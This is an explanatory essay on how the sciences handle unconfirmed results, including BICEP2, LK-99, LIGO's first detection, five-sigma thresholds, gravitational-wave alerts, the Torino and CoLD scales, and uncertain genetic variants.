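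A US Department of Energy panel reported in November that the evidence for a new nuclear process was not persuasive. It advised against special funding for cold fusion but was open to modest support for well-designed experiments. A second review in 2004 reached much the same conclusion. The state of Utah spent millions of dollars on a National Cold Fusion Institute, which opened in August 1989 and closed in June 1991. A small group of believers has held its own conferences since 1990.

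### BICEP2 and the dust

The BICEP2 team was much more careful. BICEP2 was a small telescope at the South Pole that measured the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation Penzias and Wilson discovered. According to the theory of inflation, the universe expanded enormously in its first instant and produced gravitational waves. Those waves should have left a faint swirling pattern, called B-modes, in the polarisation.

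In March 2014 the team announced "to much fanfare" that it had found the pattern (The Christian Science Monitor, *Why the discovery of gravitational waves would be such a huge deal*). The paper was still a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2* (Ade, Aikin and colleagues, 2014), the version that a journal published in June, reports the strength of the signal as *r*, the strength of the gravitational waves relative to the ordinary ripples in the density of the early universe. It gives *r* = 0.20, which is 7.0 sigma from zero.

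The team had checked its instrument thoroughly. It repeatedly split the data in two, made a map from each half and subtracted one map from the other. A real pattern in the sky should cancel, while many instrumental faults would not, and nothing significant was left over. The signal also showed up when the team compared its maps with those from BICEP1, an older telescope with a different kind of detector. The checks correctly showed that the pattern was in the sky.

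However, dust in our own galaxy also emits polarised radiation. Its brightness changes with frequency differently from that of the microwave background, so observing at several frequencies can separate the two, but BICEP2 had observed at only one, 150 gigahertz. The older BICEP1 maps at 100 gigahertz provided only 1.7-sigma evidence against dust. The team therefore relied on dust models, which predicted a signal five to ten times weaker than the one it observed.

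The models depended on how strongly the dust was polarised, and nobody had public measurements of that for this part of the sky. In one model, the value of *r* left over after subtracting the dust was roughly

$$r \approx 0.20 - 13p^2$$

where *p* is the polarised fraction of the dust's radiation. At the usual assumption of 5%, dust accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.20. Because the fraction is squared, raising it to 13% makes dust account for the whole signal. The 7.0 sigma did not cover this uncertainty, since the team had calculated it without subtracting any dust.

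Outside cosmologists soon raised the problem. New papers from Planck, a European satellite that had mapped the whole sky, showed that the polarised fraction was typically about 4% but reached 20% in places, and tended to be higher where there was less dust, as in BICEP2's patch. Critics also noticed that the team's test against dust had included some B-modes caused by galaxies bending light. When the team corrected this, its evidence against dust weakened somewhat. In the June paper, the team concedes that dust could explain the entire excess, and thanks the outside commenters and two anonymous referees.

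Earlier measurements of the cosmic microwave background's temperature had also given reason to doubt the result, because they limited *r* to less than about 0.11 if the standard model of cosmology was right. The paper discusses ways to alter that model to fit the larger value.

*BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (Ade, Ahmed and colleagues, 2015) confirmed the signal at more than five sigma, using the Keck Array, a set of five receivers like BICEP2's, to observe the same patch of sky at the same frequency. Because the equipment was so similar, this repeat, like OPERA's run with short pulses, ruled out one class of error but could not reveal the actual one.

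Planck's map of the patch was about 20 times less sensitive than the combined BICEP2 and Keck map, but it covered seven frequencies, including 353 gigahertz, at which dust is bright. The two competing teams agreed to combine their data. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) found that the pattern at 150 gigahertz clearly matched the one at 353. It reported strong evidence for dust and no significant evidence for gravitational waves. It replaced the earlier measurement of *r*, 0.20, with an upper limit of 0.12 at 95% confidence. Inflation could still have produced weaker waves.

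### LK-99

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance and expels magnetic fields. Known superconductors need to be very cold, under great pressure, or both, so one that worked in ordinary conditions would be enormously useful. On 22 July 2023 a Korean group posted two preprints about LK-99, a compound of lead, phosphorus and oxygen with some copper added, which they said superconducted up to about 400 kelvin (127 °C). *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) lists their main evidence, including a sharp drop in resistance near that temperature and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

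LK-99 needs no high pressure and the preprints gave a recipe, so other laboratories tried to reproduce it at once. *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (Kumar, Karn and Awana, 2023) reported no bulk superconductivity about a week after the claim. In August, *On the Experimental Evidence for Possible Superconductivity in LK99* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) reported a sample that behaved as an insulator and did not expel a magnetic field. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (Timokhin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also reported no sign of superconductivity.

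These failures could not explain the Korean group's observations, and a believer could say that the others had made the material badly. Tests on an impurity settled the question. The recipe involves heating a lead compound containing sulphur with a copper compound, and one by-product is copper sulphide. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S* (2023) describes tests on copper sulphide alone. Its resistivity fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at about the temperature the Korean group had reported, but it never reached zero. The jump also came at temperatures 13 kelvin apart depending on whether the sample was warming or cooling. Such a lag is typical of a change in crystal structure, which copper sulphide undergoes.

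That made the impurity a plausible cause but did not prove it was responsible in LK-99 itself. *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) reports a more direct test, in which the jump near 380 kelvin disappeared after researchers washed the copper sulphide out of the samples. By November, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* had reproduced the anomalies in impure samples, failed to find them in a sample free of copper sulphide, and concluded "with confidence" that LK-99 was not a room-temperature superconductor.

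The partial floating also had a more ordinary explanation. *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023) lists a related paper by Guo, Li and Jia on similar samples that half floated because they were ferromagnetic, like iron.

The claim probably did little direct harm beyond taking up some weeks of work in many laboratories. But some researchers relied on it before anyone had confirmed it. *The 2023 Development of Room-Temperature Ambient-Pressure Superconductor* (2023), an August paper on the future of electricity grids, describes the Korean group's synthesis as successful.

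### How LIGO checked its first detection

LIGO's two rebuilt detectors recorded a strong signal on 14 September 2015, four days before their first official observing run was due to start. It looked just like the signal expected from two merging black holes. Software flagged it within three minutes, but the team took five months to announce it.

A passing truck or a lightning strike can shake a detector or disturb its electronics, so each site has seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other sensors to record such disturbances. These sensors can rule out a disturbance only if they are sensitive enough to detect any that is large enough to matter. To test this, the LIGO team produced noises, vibrations, radio signals and magnetic fields near the detectors and compared their effects on the sensors and on the main data. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*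 (Abbott et al., 2016) reports that any disturbance strong enough to produce the signal would have shown up clearly on the sensors. The disturbances they did record in that second could account for at most 6% of the signal's strength. The team checked about 200,000 auxiliary measurements in total, according to LIGO's *How do we know GW150914 was real?*

Many members assumed at first that the signal was another drill, faked deliberately. Kanner and Weinstein recall in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It* that a member of the 2010 injection team told them no such team was active yet. They still asked to see the secret injection channel and found nothing in it.

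The remaining explanations were accident and sabotage. When a signal enters a detector as light, it passes through a long chain of filters and controls, and computers record it at more than 30 points. In *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain*, Evans used the light sensor readings to calculate what each later recording should look like. If somebody had added the signal partway along the chain, the later recordings would have differed from the calculation, but they matched. As a positive control, Evans ran the same analysis on a fake signal that the team had added on purpose in October, and the mismatch was obvious. The team made a second fake by pushing on a mirror with a calibration laser. It caused no mismatch in the chain, but it showed clearly in the laser's own monitor.

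LIGO (2015) recorded a gap in the checks in an internal report. Someone could have plugged a device into a test socket on the electronics that push one of the mirrors, and the monitors there were not sensitive enough to detect it. The best evidence against this was photographs taken one and two weeks after the signal, which showed nothing plugged into the sockets. Evans (2015), in *How we know GW150914 was NOT an injection*, imagines a saboteur hiding iPods inside the equipment at both sites, and concludes that a fake was not impossible but would have needed a conspiracy among LIGO's most knowledgeable people.

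**The background.** The team also had to work out how often noise alone would imitate such a signal. Nobody can shield a detector from gravitational waves, so there is no way to record a stretch of pure noise. Instead the analysts shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's. A real wave crosses from one site to the other in at most 10 milliseconds, so with a much longer shift any matching pair of events has to be a coincidence. They used 16 days of data and about ten million different shifts, which gave them the equivalent of 608,000 years of noise. Nothing in it was as strong as the signal. They divided by three, because the search had sorted events into three classes and so had three chances of a fluke, and concluded that noise would do this less than once in 203,000 years. The chance of its happening within the 16 days was then

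$$\frac{16\ \text{days}}{203{,}000\ \text{years}} \approx 2\times10^{-7}$$

or about 5.1 sigma. Collecting the 16 days took until 20 October, since both detectors had to be running properly at once, and the team left them as nearly unchanged as it could in the meantime.

Time shifts measure only noise that is independent at the two sites. A disturbance that affected both at the same moment, such as a large magnetic storm, would not appear in the 608,000 years of time-shifted data. The team therefore also needed sensors to check for such disturbances. BICEP2's result had a higher statistical significance, but the team had no equivalent check for dust.

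Some team members wanted to wait for a second event, as some had in 2010. A weaker one arrived on 12 October, though noise had about a 2% chance of producing it, and a clear one followed in late December. The team announced the discovery on 11 February 2016, after a journal had reviewed and accepted the paper.

LIGO's detection stayed secret for 11 days. On 25 September the cosmologist Lawrence Krauss, who was not a member of LIGO, tweeted a rumour of a detection, and told Scientific American that it had a 10–15% chance of being right. On 11 January he tweeted that independent sources had confirmed it, and headlines followed around the world. LIGO's spokesperson, Gabriela González, would say only that the team was still analysing its data. She told a reporter, in a story republished by AlterNet (2016), that the team planned to have important results peer-reviewed before announcing them. In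 Scientific American's *Gravitational Wave Rumors in Overdrive* she worried about "creating false expectations", but Laura Cadonati, who led the data analysis, found the excitement energising and said the team had to learn to live with leaks.

Physics Today's *Physics gossip vs. physics news* (2016) quotes one of Krauss's critics, the astronomer Michael Merrifield, who complained that a rumour would steal the team's glory if true and damage the credibility of science if false. Krauss answered that physicists were already discussing it among themselves and the public might as well know.

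### Was it better to announce early or late?

The best argument for early release is that outsiders may find a fault the team has missed. LK-99 supports this strongly, because the recipe was public, any well-equipped laboratory could follow it, and outsiders had tested the impurity within weeks. Cold fusion supports it less well, because Fleischmann and Pons publicised their claim before the details, and people trying to check it had to guess at parts of the experiment.

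Outsiders quickly found a weakness in the BICEP2 analysis, but they could not measure the dust without Planck's data. It would have been better scientifically for the BICEP2 team to arrange the joint analysis before announcing the result. But the Planck team was a rival looking for the same signal, and it might not have agreed to share unpublished maps before there was a public claim to test. Outsiders had even less chance of finding OPERA's loose connector.

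Scientists worry about priority because their careers depend on it, and BICEP2 had at least half a dozen competitors. But Fleischmann and Pons got no credit for being first, because their result was wrong. LIGO could wait because it had no serious rival, with Virgo offline for an upgrade and GEO not sensitive enough.

LIGO's experience suggests that a large team should expect leaks but need not let them force an early announcement. Physics World's *Science that goes chirp in the night* argues that secrecy was hopeless with 1,004 authors on the paper. According to Jeff Foust's review of *Gravity's Kiss*, its author, the sociologist Harry Collins, who followed the discovery from inside, disliked having to mislead journalists. By February the announcement surprised hardly anyone, but the team still controlled what it claimed and when. If the signal had turned out to be a fault, the team would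 have had nothing to retract. OPERA's result had also leaked, but its leaders chose to go public.

The main argument for waiting is that a false claim wastes other people's time and money. All three cases show this, cold fusion most clearly, because a government built an institute on it. The harm can be worse in medicine, as when patients took antiretroviral drugs because of the XMRV claim. Running a second cell with ordinary water or testing the resistance of copper sulphide would have been very cheap by comparison.

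Mistaken announcements also make people slower to believe the next claim. Physics Today noted that a January 2016 article on the LIGO rumours opened with a reminder that BICEP2's discovery of gravitational waves had been a mistake. The physicist Robert McNees warned in Engineering News' *Gravitational wave rumour has scientific world in a spin* that each exciting rumour that comes to nothing slightly erodes public confidence. Nobody in these accounts measured the effect, so its size is a guess. Physics World suggests that LIGO's caution may have been partly a response to BICEP2 and OPERA.

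Waiting makes most sense when the team can do the missing check itself without much time or expense. Fleischmann and Pons could have done so, and the Korean group probably could have too. The BICEP2 case is harder to judge because the team had done nearly everything it could with its own telescope. It could have announced a polarisation signal of unknown origin, much as Penzias and Wilson reported an unexplained excess and left the cosmology to others. That claim would have drawn the same experts to the dust problem, and it would still be correct.

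Three failures and one success are not a fair sample, though, because people remember the early announcements that went wrong and think of the ones that proved right simply as discoveries. LIGO also had a much stronger basis for its claim than the others. General relativity predicted the shape of the signal in detail, and astronomers had known since the 1970s, from observing two neutron stars slowly spiral together, that gravitational waves carry energy away. A team with equally good data but no such theory would have had good reason to wait for a second event.

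## What provisional labels do the sciences use?

In their 2010 rehearsal, LIGO's members argued over whether a paper's title should claim a detection or only evidence for one. Some fields avoid part of this argument by agreeing in advance on a few labels and the criteria for each. Particle physicists, gravitational-wave astronomers, asteroid trackers and scientists looking for life on other planets all have such a system. The systems differ most in whether anyone knows how often a labelled result turns out to be wrong.

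### Evidence and observation in particle physics

Particle physicists call an excess of events "evidence" for a new effect if it reaches three sigma, and an "observation" or "discovery" if it reaches five. Random error alone produces an excess of five sigma or more about once in 3.5 million tries. The team that made the measurement calculates its significance. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, reports that journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" in a title, abstract or conclusion for anything less than five sigma.

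A result's label can move up or down with more data, because a real effect should become more significant and a fluke should fade. Physicists don't formally withdraw the label when an excess disappears. A paper that reported a three-sigma excess still describes its own data accurately, and a later paper with more data supersedes it.

The five-sigma threshold goes back to a 1968 calculation, made when physicists looked for new particles as bumps in histograms and many of the particles they had announced failed to reappear. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, report that Arthur Rosenfeld estimated the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would then produce about 135 bumps of three sigma and 3 of four sigma every year, but one of five sigma only about once in 35 years. Rosenfeld advised theorists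 to wait for nearly five sigma, and experimenters to treat anything smaller as a reason to repeat the experiment.

People are also bad at judging bumps by eye. In his Nobel lecture, Luis Alvarez described a program called GAME, which mixed a physicist's real histogram with a hundred fakes simulated from a smooth curve. The first physicist to use it judged two of the fakes significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

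Physicists can now calculate part of the correction for the *look-elsewhere effect*, the greater chance of finding a large excess somewhere when they search in many places. The *local* probability is the chance that random error would produce such a large excess at the mass where the team found it, and the *global* probability is the chance that it would do so anywhere in the range the team searched. To find the global probability, the team simulates many sets of data with no new particle, searches each one exactly as it searched the real data, and counts how often the largest excess is at least as large as the real one.

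Checking a five-sigma excess this way would take around ten million simulations. Teams therefore often run only about a hundred, count how often weak excesses appear, and extrapolate. The global probability divided by the local one is the *trial factor*, and in a simple search it is roughly

$$1 + 1.25 \times N \times Z$$

where *Z* is the local significance in sigma and *N* is the number of effectively independent places in the range. In one published example *N* was 5.58. A three-sigma excess then has a trial factor of about 22, so a local probability of 0.13% becomes a global one of about 3%, which is less than two sigma. When physicists on the ATLAS detector at CERN announced the Higgs boson in 2012, their signal was 5.9 sigma locally and 5.1 globally, a trial factor of about 100.

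The "elsewhere" in the look-elsewhere effect has no natural limit. An excess that looks striking to a student who ran one search may look ordinary to the head of a laboratory that runs hundreds. Teams correct only for the range of their own search, and still compare the uncorrected significance with the five-sigma threshold. Grosso and colleagues think teams should use the corrected significance and state exactly which range it covers.

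The bump at 750 GeV (giga-electronvolts, a unit of particle mass) is a good test of the system. In 2015 ATLAS and CMS, two separate detectors at CERN, both recorded more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near that value, where no known particle exists. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) gives the significance as 3.9 sigma in ATLAS and 3.4 in CMS. Both exceed the threshold for evidence. But Grosso and colleagues note that trial factors of several hundred are common, and a factor of 300 would reduce 3.9 sigma to about 2.2.

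The bump looked more convincing because both detectors showed it, and a loose cable in one could not have affected the other. But separate equipment does not prevent flukes, and the two teams make so many graphs that a few will have bumps in similar places by chance. The bump went away in 2016 with more data. Neither team had to retract a discovery, because neither had reached five sigma.

### Gravitational-wave alerts

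The physicists at CERN could leave the bump unresolved until they had more data. Gravitational-wave astronomers have much less time, because any light from two colliding neutron stars soon fades, and other astronomers need to know where to point their telescopes. The teams running LIGO, Virgo and the Japanese detector KAGRA therefore publish candidates before anybody has looked at them. In their fourth observing run, from May 2023 to November 2025, the first notice typically went out about half a minute after the merger.

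*Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy* (Sharma Chaudhary, Toivonen and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that lead to a gravitational-wave alert. Several programs search the data as it arrives, most of them by comparing it with the predicted shapes of merger signals. When a program finds a candidate, it calculates a *false-alarm rate*, which is how often noise alone would produce something at least as convincing. Other software then combines candidates that arrive within a second of each other into a single event, estimates where in the sky it came from, and sends an alert if the false-alarm rate is low enough.

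The limit for a public alert is two false alarms a day, so many alerts are noise. A merger candidate counts as *significant* only if its search would produce a false alarm like it less than once in six months, according to LIGO's *Data Analysis*, a guide for astronomers. For other kinds of burst, the limit is once in three years. Because several merger searches run at once, the collaboration applies a trial factor here too, and the combined limit for these searches is about one false alarm a month.

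A significant candidate can go through up to four notices:

- Software sends the *preliminary* notice automatically.
- The *initial* notice means that the Rapid Response Team, a group of scientists from the collaboration, has checked the candidate and kept it.
- An *update* gives a better position or a revised significance.
- A *retraction* withdraws the candidate.

Weaker candidates get only the preliminary notice, and astronomers have to wait for the final catalogue to learn more. But the team can promote a weaker candidate if another observatory records a matching event, such as a burst of gamma rays. A separate early-warning notice covers signals that the software detects before the two objects merge.

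Merger alerts also carry class probabilities, the chances that the source was two neutron stars, a neutron star and a black hole, two black holes, or noise. These probabilities differ from the false-alarm rate because they also depend on how common each kind of merger is. In the fourth run the collaboration added a probability that one of the objects is lighter than the Sun, since such an object would be hard to explain with ordinary astrophysics. As a large positive control, it tested the whole system on a week of simulated data containing known signals.

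An alert's classification can change without a retraction. In April 2024, alert S240422ed prompted astronomers to search for the glow that a neutron star can leave when it merges with a black hole. *GWSkyNet-Multi II* (2025) notes that the collaboration never retracted the alert but later reclassified it as a glitch.

In the first part of the run, the collaboration issued 93 significant alerts for mergers and retracted 11, according to *GWTC-4.0* (2025), the catalogue for that period. In the second part, 114 of 1,820 alerts were significant, and 9 of those were retracted, according to *GWTC-5.0* (2026). Across both parts, the collaboration retracted 20 of 207 significant alerts, or about 10%. *Limits on the Ejecta Mass During the Search for Kilonovae* (2025) reports 18 retractions by late July 2024, all within about an hour of the alert.

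Seven of the 20 retracted alerts came from early-warning searches. In each of the other 13, only one search had found the candidate significant. *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts* (2026) gives causes for some of the retractions in the second part of the run. In three cases, scattered light in a detector had overlapped the supposed signal. In a fourth, accelerometers had recorded a disturbance at the site.

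The Rapid Response Team doesn't catch everything. When the collaboration later analysed the first part of the run more thoroughly, five candidates it had never retracted failed to meet even a threshold of one false alarm a year. Altogether, 16 of the 93 candidates (17%) did not hold up.

These counts allow a rough check of the false-alarm rate. The first part of the run lasted nearly eight months, so at one false alarm a month, noise should have produced about eight. Twelve candidates failed, not counting the four early-warning retractions, which have a separate limit. That is somewhat more than eight, but chance could account for the difference, and some of the five unconfirmed candidates may have been real.

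### The Torino scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

The Torino scale rates the danger an asteroid poses from 0, meaning no real hazard, to 10, meaning a certain impact that would probably devastate the planet. The level depends on the probability of an impact and on the asteroid's size. A centre at NASA, another at the European Space Agency (ESA) and a third called NEODyS calculate the probability separately from the same telescope observations. The level changes whenever new observations change the calculated orbit enough.

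A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was roughly 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to severely damage a local region. The centres soon found it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

| Date | Published chance of impact | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2024 | under 1% | 1 |
| 27 January 2025 | 1% | 3 |
| 18 February | 2.8% to 3.1%, depending on the centre | 3 |
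| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 |
| 25 February | 0.001% | 0 |

The calculations are automatic, but people had some influence on when the level changed. In the presentation *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, NASA orbit specialist Farnocchia (2025) describes how the three centres met several times in late January because their results differed slightly. They compared how much weight each gave to different observations and which ones it had thrown out. They decided that small differences didn't matter but that they should all cross 1% at the same time, which they did on 27 January. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, which coordinates observers, issued its first official notice of a possible impact.

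By then only larger telescopes could usefully follow the asteroid. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) report in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that a full moon stopped observations from 9 to 15 February. Some of the world's largest telescopes then took over. On 19 February new measurements from one of them, the Very Large Telescope in Chile, halved the probability of impact, and within a week the threat had gone.

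Many people find it alarming when the probability of an impact rises, but a rise is normal even if the asteroid is going to miss. Imagine all the places where the asteroid might be on the day as a long line, with the Earth covering 1% of it. New observations rule out a tenth of the line. Nine times out of ten the part they rule out doesn't include the Earth, which now covers a larger share of what remains:

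$$\frac{1\%}{0.9} \approx 1.11\%$$

One time in ten, the part of the line that is ruled out includes the Earth, and the probability drops to zero. A small rise is therefore much more likely than a fall at each step, but the average of the possible outcomes is still 1%, so the centres couldn't publish a lower figure in anticipation of a fall. If the Earth stays on the line through ten such rounds, which happens about a third of the time, the probability reaches 2.9%, close to the peak for 2024 YR4.

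An asteroid that was going to hit the Earth would show the same early rise, but its impact probability would keep climbing. On 31 January Farnocchia's group simulated how this asteroid's probability might change by April, when the asteroid would become too faint to follow from the ground. The probability rose above 20% in the worst case, but was likely to drop below 0.1%. According to the official description of Level 3, reported by NBC New York, new observations will most likely move the asteroid to Level 0.

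Old images can also end an alert. In December 2004, Apophis, a much larger asteroid, reached an impact probability of almost 3% and Level 4, the highest rating any asteroid has had. A few days later, astronomers found it in archived images taken three months before its discovery, and these ruled out the most likely impact.

The Torino scale covers only impacts with the Earth, and 2024 YR4 still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. Astronomers predicted that the asteroid would cross a plane near the Earth about 269,000 kilometres out along one axis, with a standard deviation of 23,000 kilometres. To hit the Moon, it had to cross between 257,870 and 260,500 kilometres, a range that contains about 4% of a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

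The James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026, when it was far too faint for telescopes on the ground. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that three groups measured its position separately and their results agreed. The new prediction was 280,610 ± 720 kilometres, about 28 standard deviations outside the strip. It also ruled out any impact with the Earth in the next 100 years.

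### The CoLD scale and a spotted rock on Mars

Astronomers can settle whether an asteroid will hit Earth with time and better telescopes, but a claim about alien life can stay unresolved for decades. In 1996 a group of scientists concluded that several features of a Martian meteorite, ALH84001, were together evidence of early life on Mars. Other researchers then developed a non-biological explanation for the features, and most scientists now think they are probably not signs of life.

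Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021), in *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth*, argue that this useful research came to look like a failure because everyone treated the question as yes or no. They proposed the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale as an example of something better. In slightly simplified form, its seven steps are:

1. Find a possible sign of life.
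2. Rule out contamination.
3. Show that life could have produced the sign in that environment.
4. Rule out the known non-biological explanations.
5. Find a second, independent sign.
6. Rule out explanations that other scientists suggest after the announcement.
7. Make follow-up observations of something that life there should also have produced.

A result can move down as well as up, for example if someone later finds contamination. Green and colleagues put the meteorite at level 3. They did not propose a body to assign or withdraw levels, so anyone can say where a result belongs. NASA also refers scientists to separate "standards of evidence" drafted by a group of researchers. The US National Academies published a review of that group's report in 2022.

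One weakness of the scale is that discoveries don't have to follow its steps in order. Jocelyn Bell found a second pulsar, which is roughly step 5, before anyone had a good natural explanation for the first. Step 4 is also hard to complete permanently, because a team can rule out only the explanations that somebody has thought of. Green and colleagues saw part of the problem and asked whether the scale needs more than one dimension. They also left open how uncertainty about each piece of evidence should affect overall confidence.

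In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover examined a reddish mudstone, nicknamed Cheyava Falls, in an ancient river valley on Mars. The rock contains organic carbon and has pale spots with dark rims, like a leopard's. NASA placed it on step 1 of the scale that month. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mars Rover Finds Three Possible Signs of Ancient Life* reports that Paul Byrne, a planetary geologist outside the project, took it for now as a sign of chemical change in rocks that were probably wet.

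After a year of analysis and peer review, the rover team published the result in September 2025 as a "potential biosignature". NASA JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) defines this as something that might have a biological origin but needs more study before anyone can decide. The spots contain vivianite and greigite, two iron minerals that on Earth often occur near decaying matter or come from microbes. They can also form without life, in hot or acidic conditions or with the help of organic compounds. The team found no sign that the rock had been hot or acidic, but didn't know whether its organic compounds could have driven the reactions at low temperatures.

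The rock therefore clearly reaches level 1, and there is a reasonable case for level 3. The spots seem to have formed in the rock itself, so they are unlikely to be contamination from the rover, and microbes could have lived in the wet, carbon-rich mud. The rock does not reach level 4, because the team says it cannot rule out non-biological explanations. Some of the evidence for level 4 already exists, however, so results have again arrived out of order. Green and colleagues expected in 2021 that the rover alone could reach level 3 at most. The 2025 announcement describes the scale but does not give the rock a level.

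The rock's status has not changed since then. In July 2026 researchers published a closer study of the carbon in Cheyava Falls and in another rock about 100 metres away. The carbon resembles carbon that living things leave on Earth, but also carbon from non-biological processes on Earth and in meteorites. Kyle Uckert, who helped lead the study, said in Geo News' *Nasa rover takes a closer look at organic carbon on Mars* (2026) that the study did not favour either origin. Perseverance has drilled a sample of Cheyava Falls, but its instruments cannot settle the question, so laboratories on Earth would have to test the sample.

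### Which labels have a known error rate?

| System | What sets the label | Who decides | How the label ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | Sigma, with bars at three and five | The team, with journals policing the word "discovery" | A later paper with more data |
| Gravitational-wave alerts | False-alarm rate, then a human check | Software, then the Rapid Response Team | A retraction notice or a new classification |
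| Torino scale | Chance of impact and size | Three centres that compare results | The level drops as the orbit improves |
| CoLD scale | Which of seven kinds of evidence exist | Nobody in particular | Other scientists find contamination or a better explanation |

Gravitational-wave alerts have the best-tested error rate, because there are hundreds of them and the collaboration later finds out which ones hold up. The share of alerts that are false depends on how common mergers are, so it differs from the false-alarm rate. In the first part of the run, 16 significant candidates failed and 77 survived. If mergers were ten times rarer and the detectors just as noisy, about 16 would fail and only eight would survive, making two-thirds of the alerts wrong at the same false-alarm rate. The class probabilities try to account for this by including the merger rate.

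In particle physics, sigma has a precise meaning for random error within the range the team searched. The thresholds of three and five sigma are conventions, and no one can calculate how much margin they should leave for underestimated systematic errors and uncounted searches. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* argues that these problems vary so much between experiments that using the same threshold for all of them is not reasonable.

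The chance of an asteroid impact is also calculated, but astronomers can hardly check it against outcomes, because serious alerts are very rare and, if the 3% figures are right, only about one in 33 such asteroids would hit. They can check the method indirectly by seeing whether asteroids appear where the calculations put them. When the Webb telescope found 2024 YR4 in 2026, it was only half a standard deviation from its predicted position. The boundaries between Torino levels, however, are a judgement about how much attention a danger deserves.

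CoLD levels rest on judgement alone. Nobody has confirmed life beyond the Earth, so nobody can measure how often a level 3 result turns out to be life. The meteorite that Green and colleagues put at level 3 probably contains no life.

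## When should a provisional label be used or withheld?

Whether people should act on a labelled result depends on what they stand to gain or lose, as well as on how often such results turn out to be wrong. Astronomers took a 1% chance of an asteroid impact very seriously, but few people would have major surgery if there were only a 1% chance that they needed it.

### A rule for acting on an unconfirmed result

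Suppose a result has a probability *p* of being real. If people act on it early and it is real, they gain a benefit *B*. If they act and it is a false alarm, they pay a cost *C*. On average, acting now is better than not acting if

$$pB > (1-p)C$$

If *p* is 0.1 and, in arbitrary units, *C* is 2 and *B* is 50, the left side is 5 and the right side is 1.8, so people should act even though the result is probably false. If *B* is only 5, the left side is 0.5 and they should wait. The lowest probability at which acting makes sense is *C*/(*B* + *C*), which is about 4% when *B* is 50 and 29% when it is 5.

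The rule applies to actions, so the same result can justify one but not another. After the XMRV claim, for example, asking patients with chronic fatigue syndrome not to give blood was a minor inconvenience to them and might have protected many others. Taking antiretroviral drugs was much harder to justify.

A quick, decisive test can make it better to wait. With *B* at 50, acting now gains 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 on average. Suppose a test next week will settle the question, and a week's delay loses 5 of the 50 units of benefit. People who wait and act only if the test confirms the result gain 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 on average, with nothing subtracted for false alarms. Waiting is therefore better if running the test uses up less than the difference of 1.3 units. If it uses up nothing, acting at once is better only when the delay loses more than 18 of the 50 units.

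In practice *p*, *B* and *C* are usually guesses. A team that announces early gets the credit if it is right, but other laboratories or patients bear much of the harm if it is wrong. The team may therefore expect to benefit from announcing early even when everyone else would be better off if it waited.

### What a label adds

A label is a middle option between silence and full action, because it can prompt people to take a precaution that loses little if the result is false. In the earlier case where *B* is 5, acting loses 1.3 on average. If a precaution would secure 4 of the 5 units when the result is real and lose only 0.2 when it is false, its average gain is 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22, so telling people is worthwhile.

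But this assumes that people respect the label. Each person who ignores it and takes the full action loses 1.3 on average instead of gaining 0.22. If more than about one in seven do this, saying nothing would have been better.

A provisional label is most justified when other people have to act soon, as with gravitational-wave alerts, or can help with the checking. It also makes sense if the news is going to leak, because people would otherwise hear a rumour with no caveats. A false alarm does less harm if the team can quickly withdraw the label and reach everyone who saw it.

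The team should withhold a provisional label if a cheap test is due soon, or if readers are likely to mistake the label for a finding, as some newspapers did with OPERA's "anomaly". The most serious objection to using a label is that people may act on it in ways they cannot undo, even if the team later withdraws it.

### Variants of uncertain significance

Medical genetics is a good test of these reasons because a single laboratory has given a provisional label to results for hundreds of thousands of people. A *variant* is a difference between a person's DNA and the reference sequence. Some variants cause disease and many are harmless, but often nobody knows which kind a particular variant is.

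In *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015) sort genetic variants into five categories: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. They wrote on behalf of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology. "Likely" means more than 90% certain, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary. An earlier guideline on cancer genes had used 95%, but they thought doctors and patients would tolerate slightly more error. The uncertain category therefore covers variants with a 10% to 90% chance of causing disease, though for most variants nobody has enough data to calculate that chance.

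Richards and colleagues advise doctors not to base clinical decisions on an uncertain variant, but to try to get it reclassified and perhaps monitor the patient for the disease in the meantime. According to *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, the committee considered 90% confidence enough for doctors to act. Taken literally, a 90% threshold means that *C* is nine times *B*, so the harm of treating a harmless variant is nine times the benefit of treating a harmful one. That threshold may be reasonable for removing a healthy organ, but it would be far too strict for an extra scan. Cardiologists make a similar distinction. *From Genomics to Precision Cardiology* cites a 2018 guideline that an uncertain variant alone should not lead to irreversible steps such as implanting a defibrillator.

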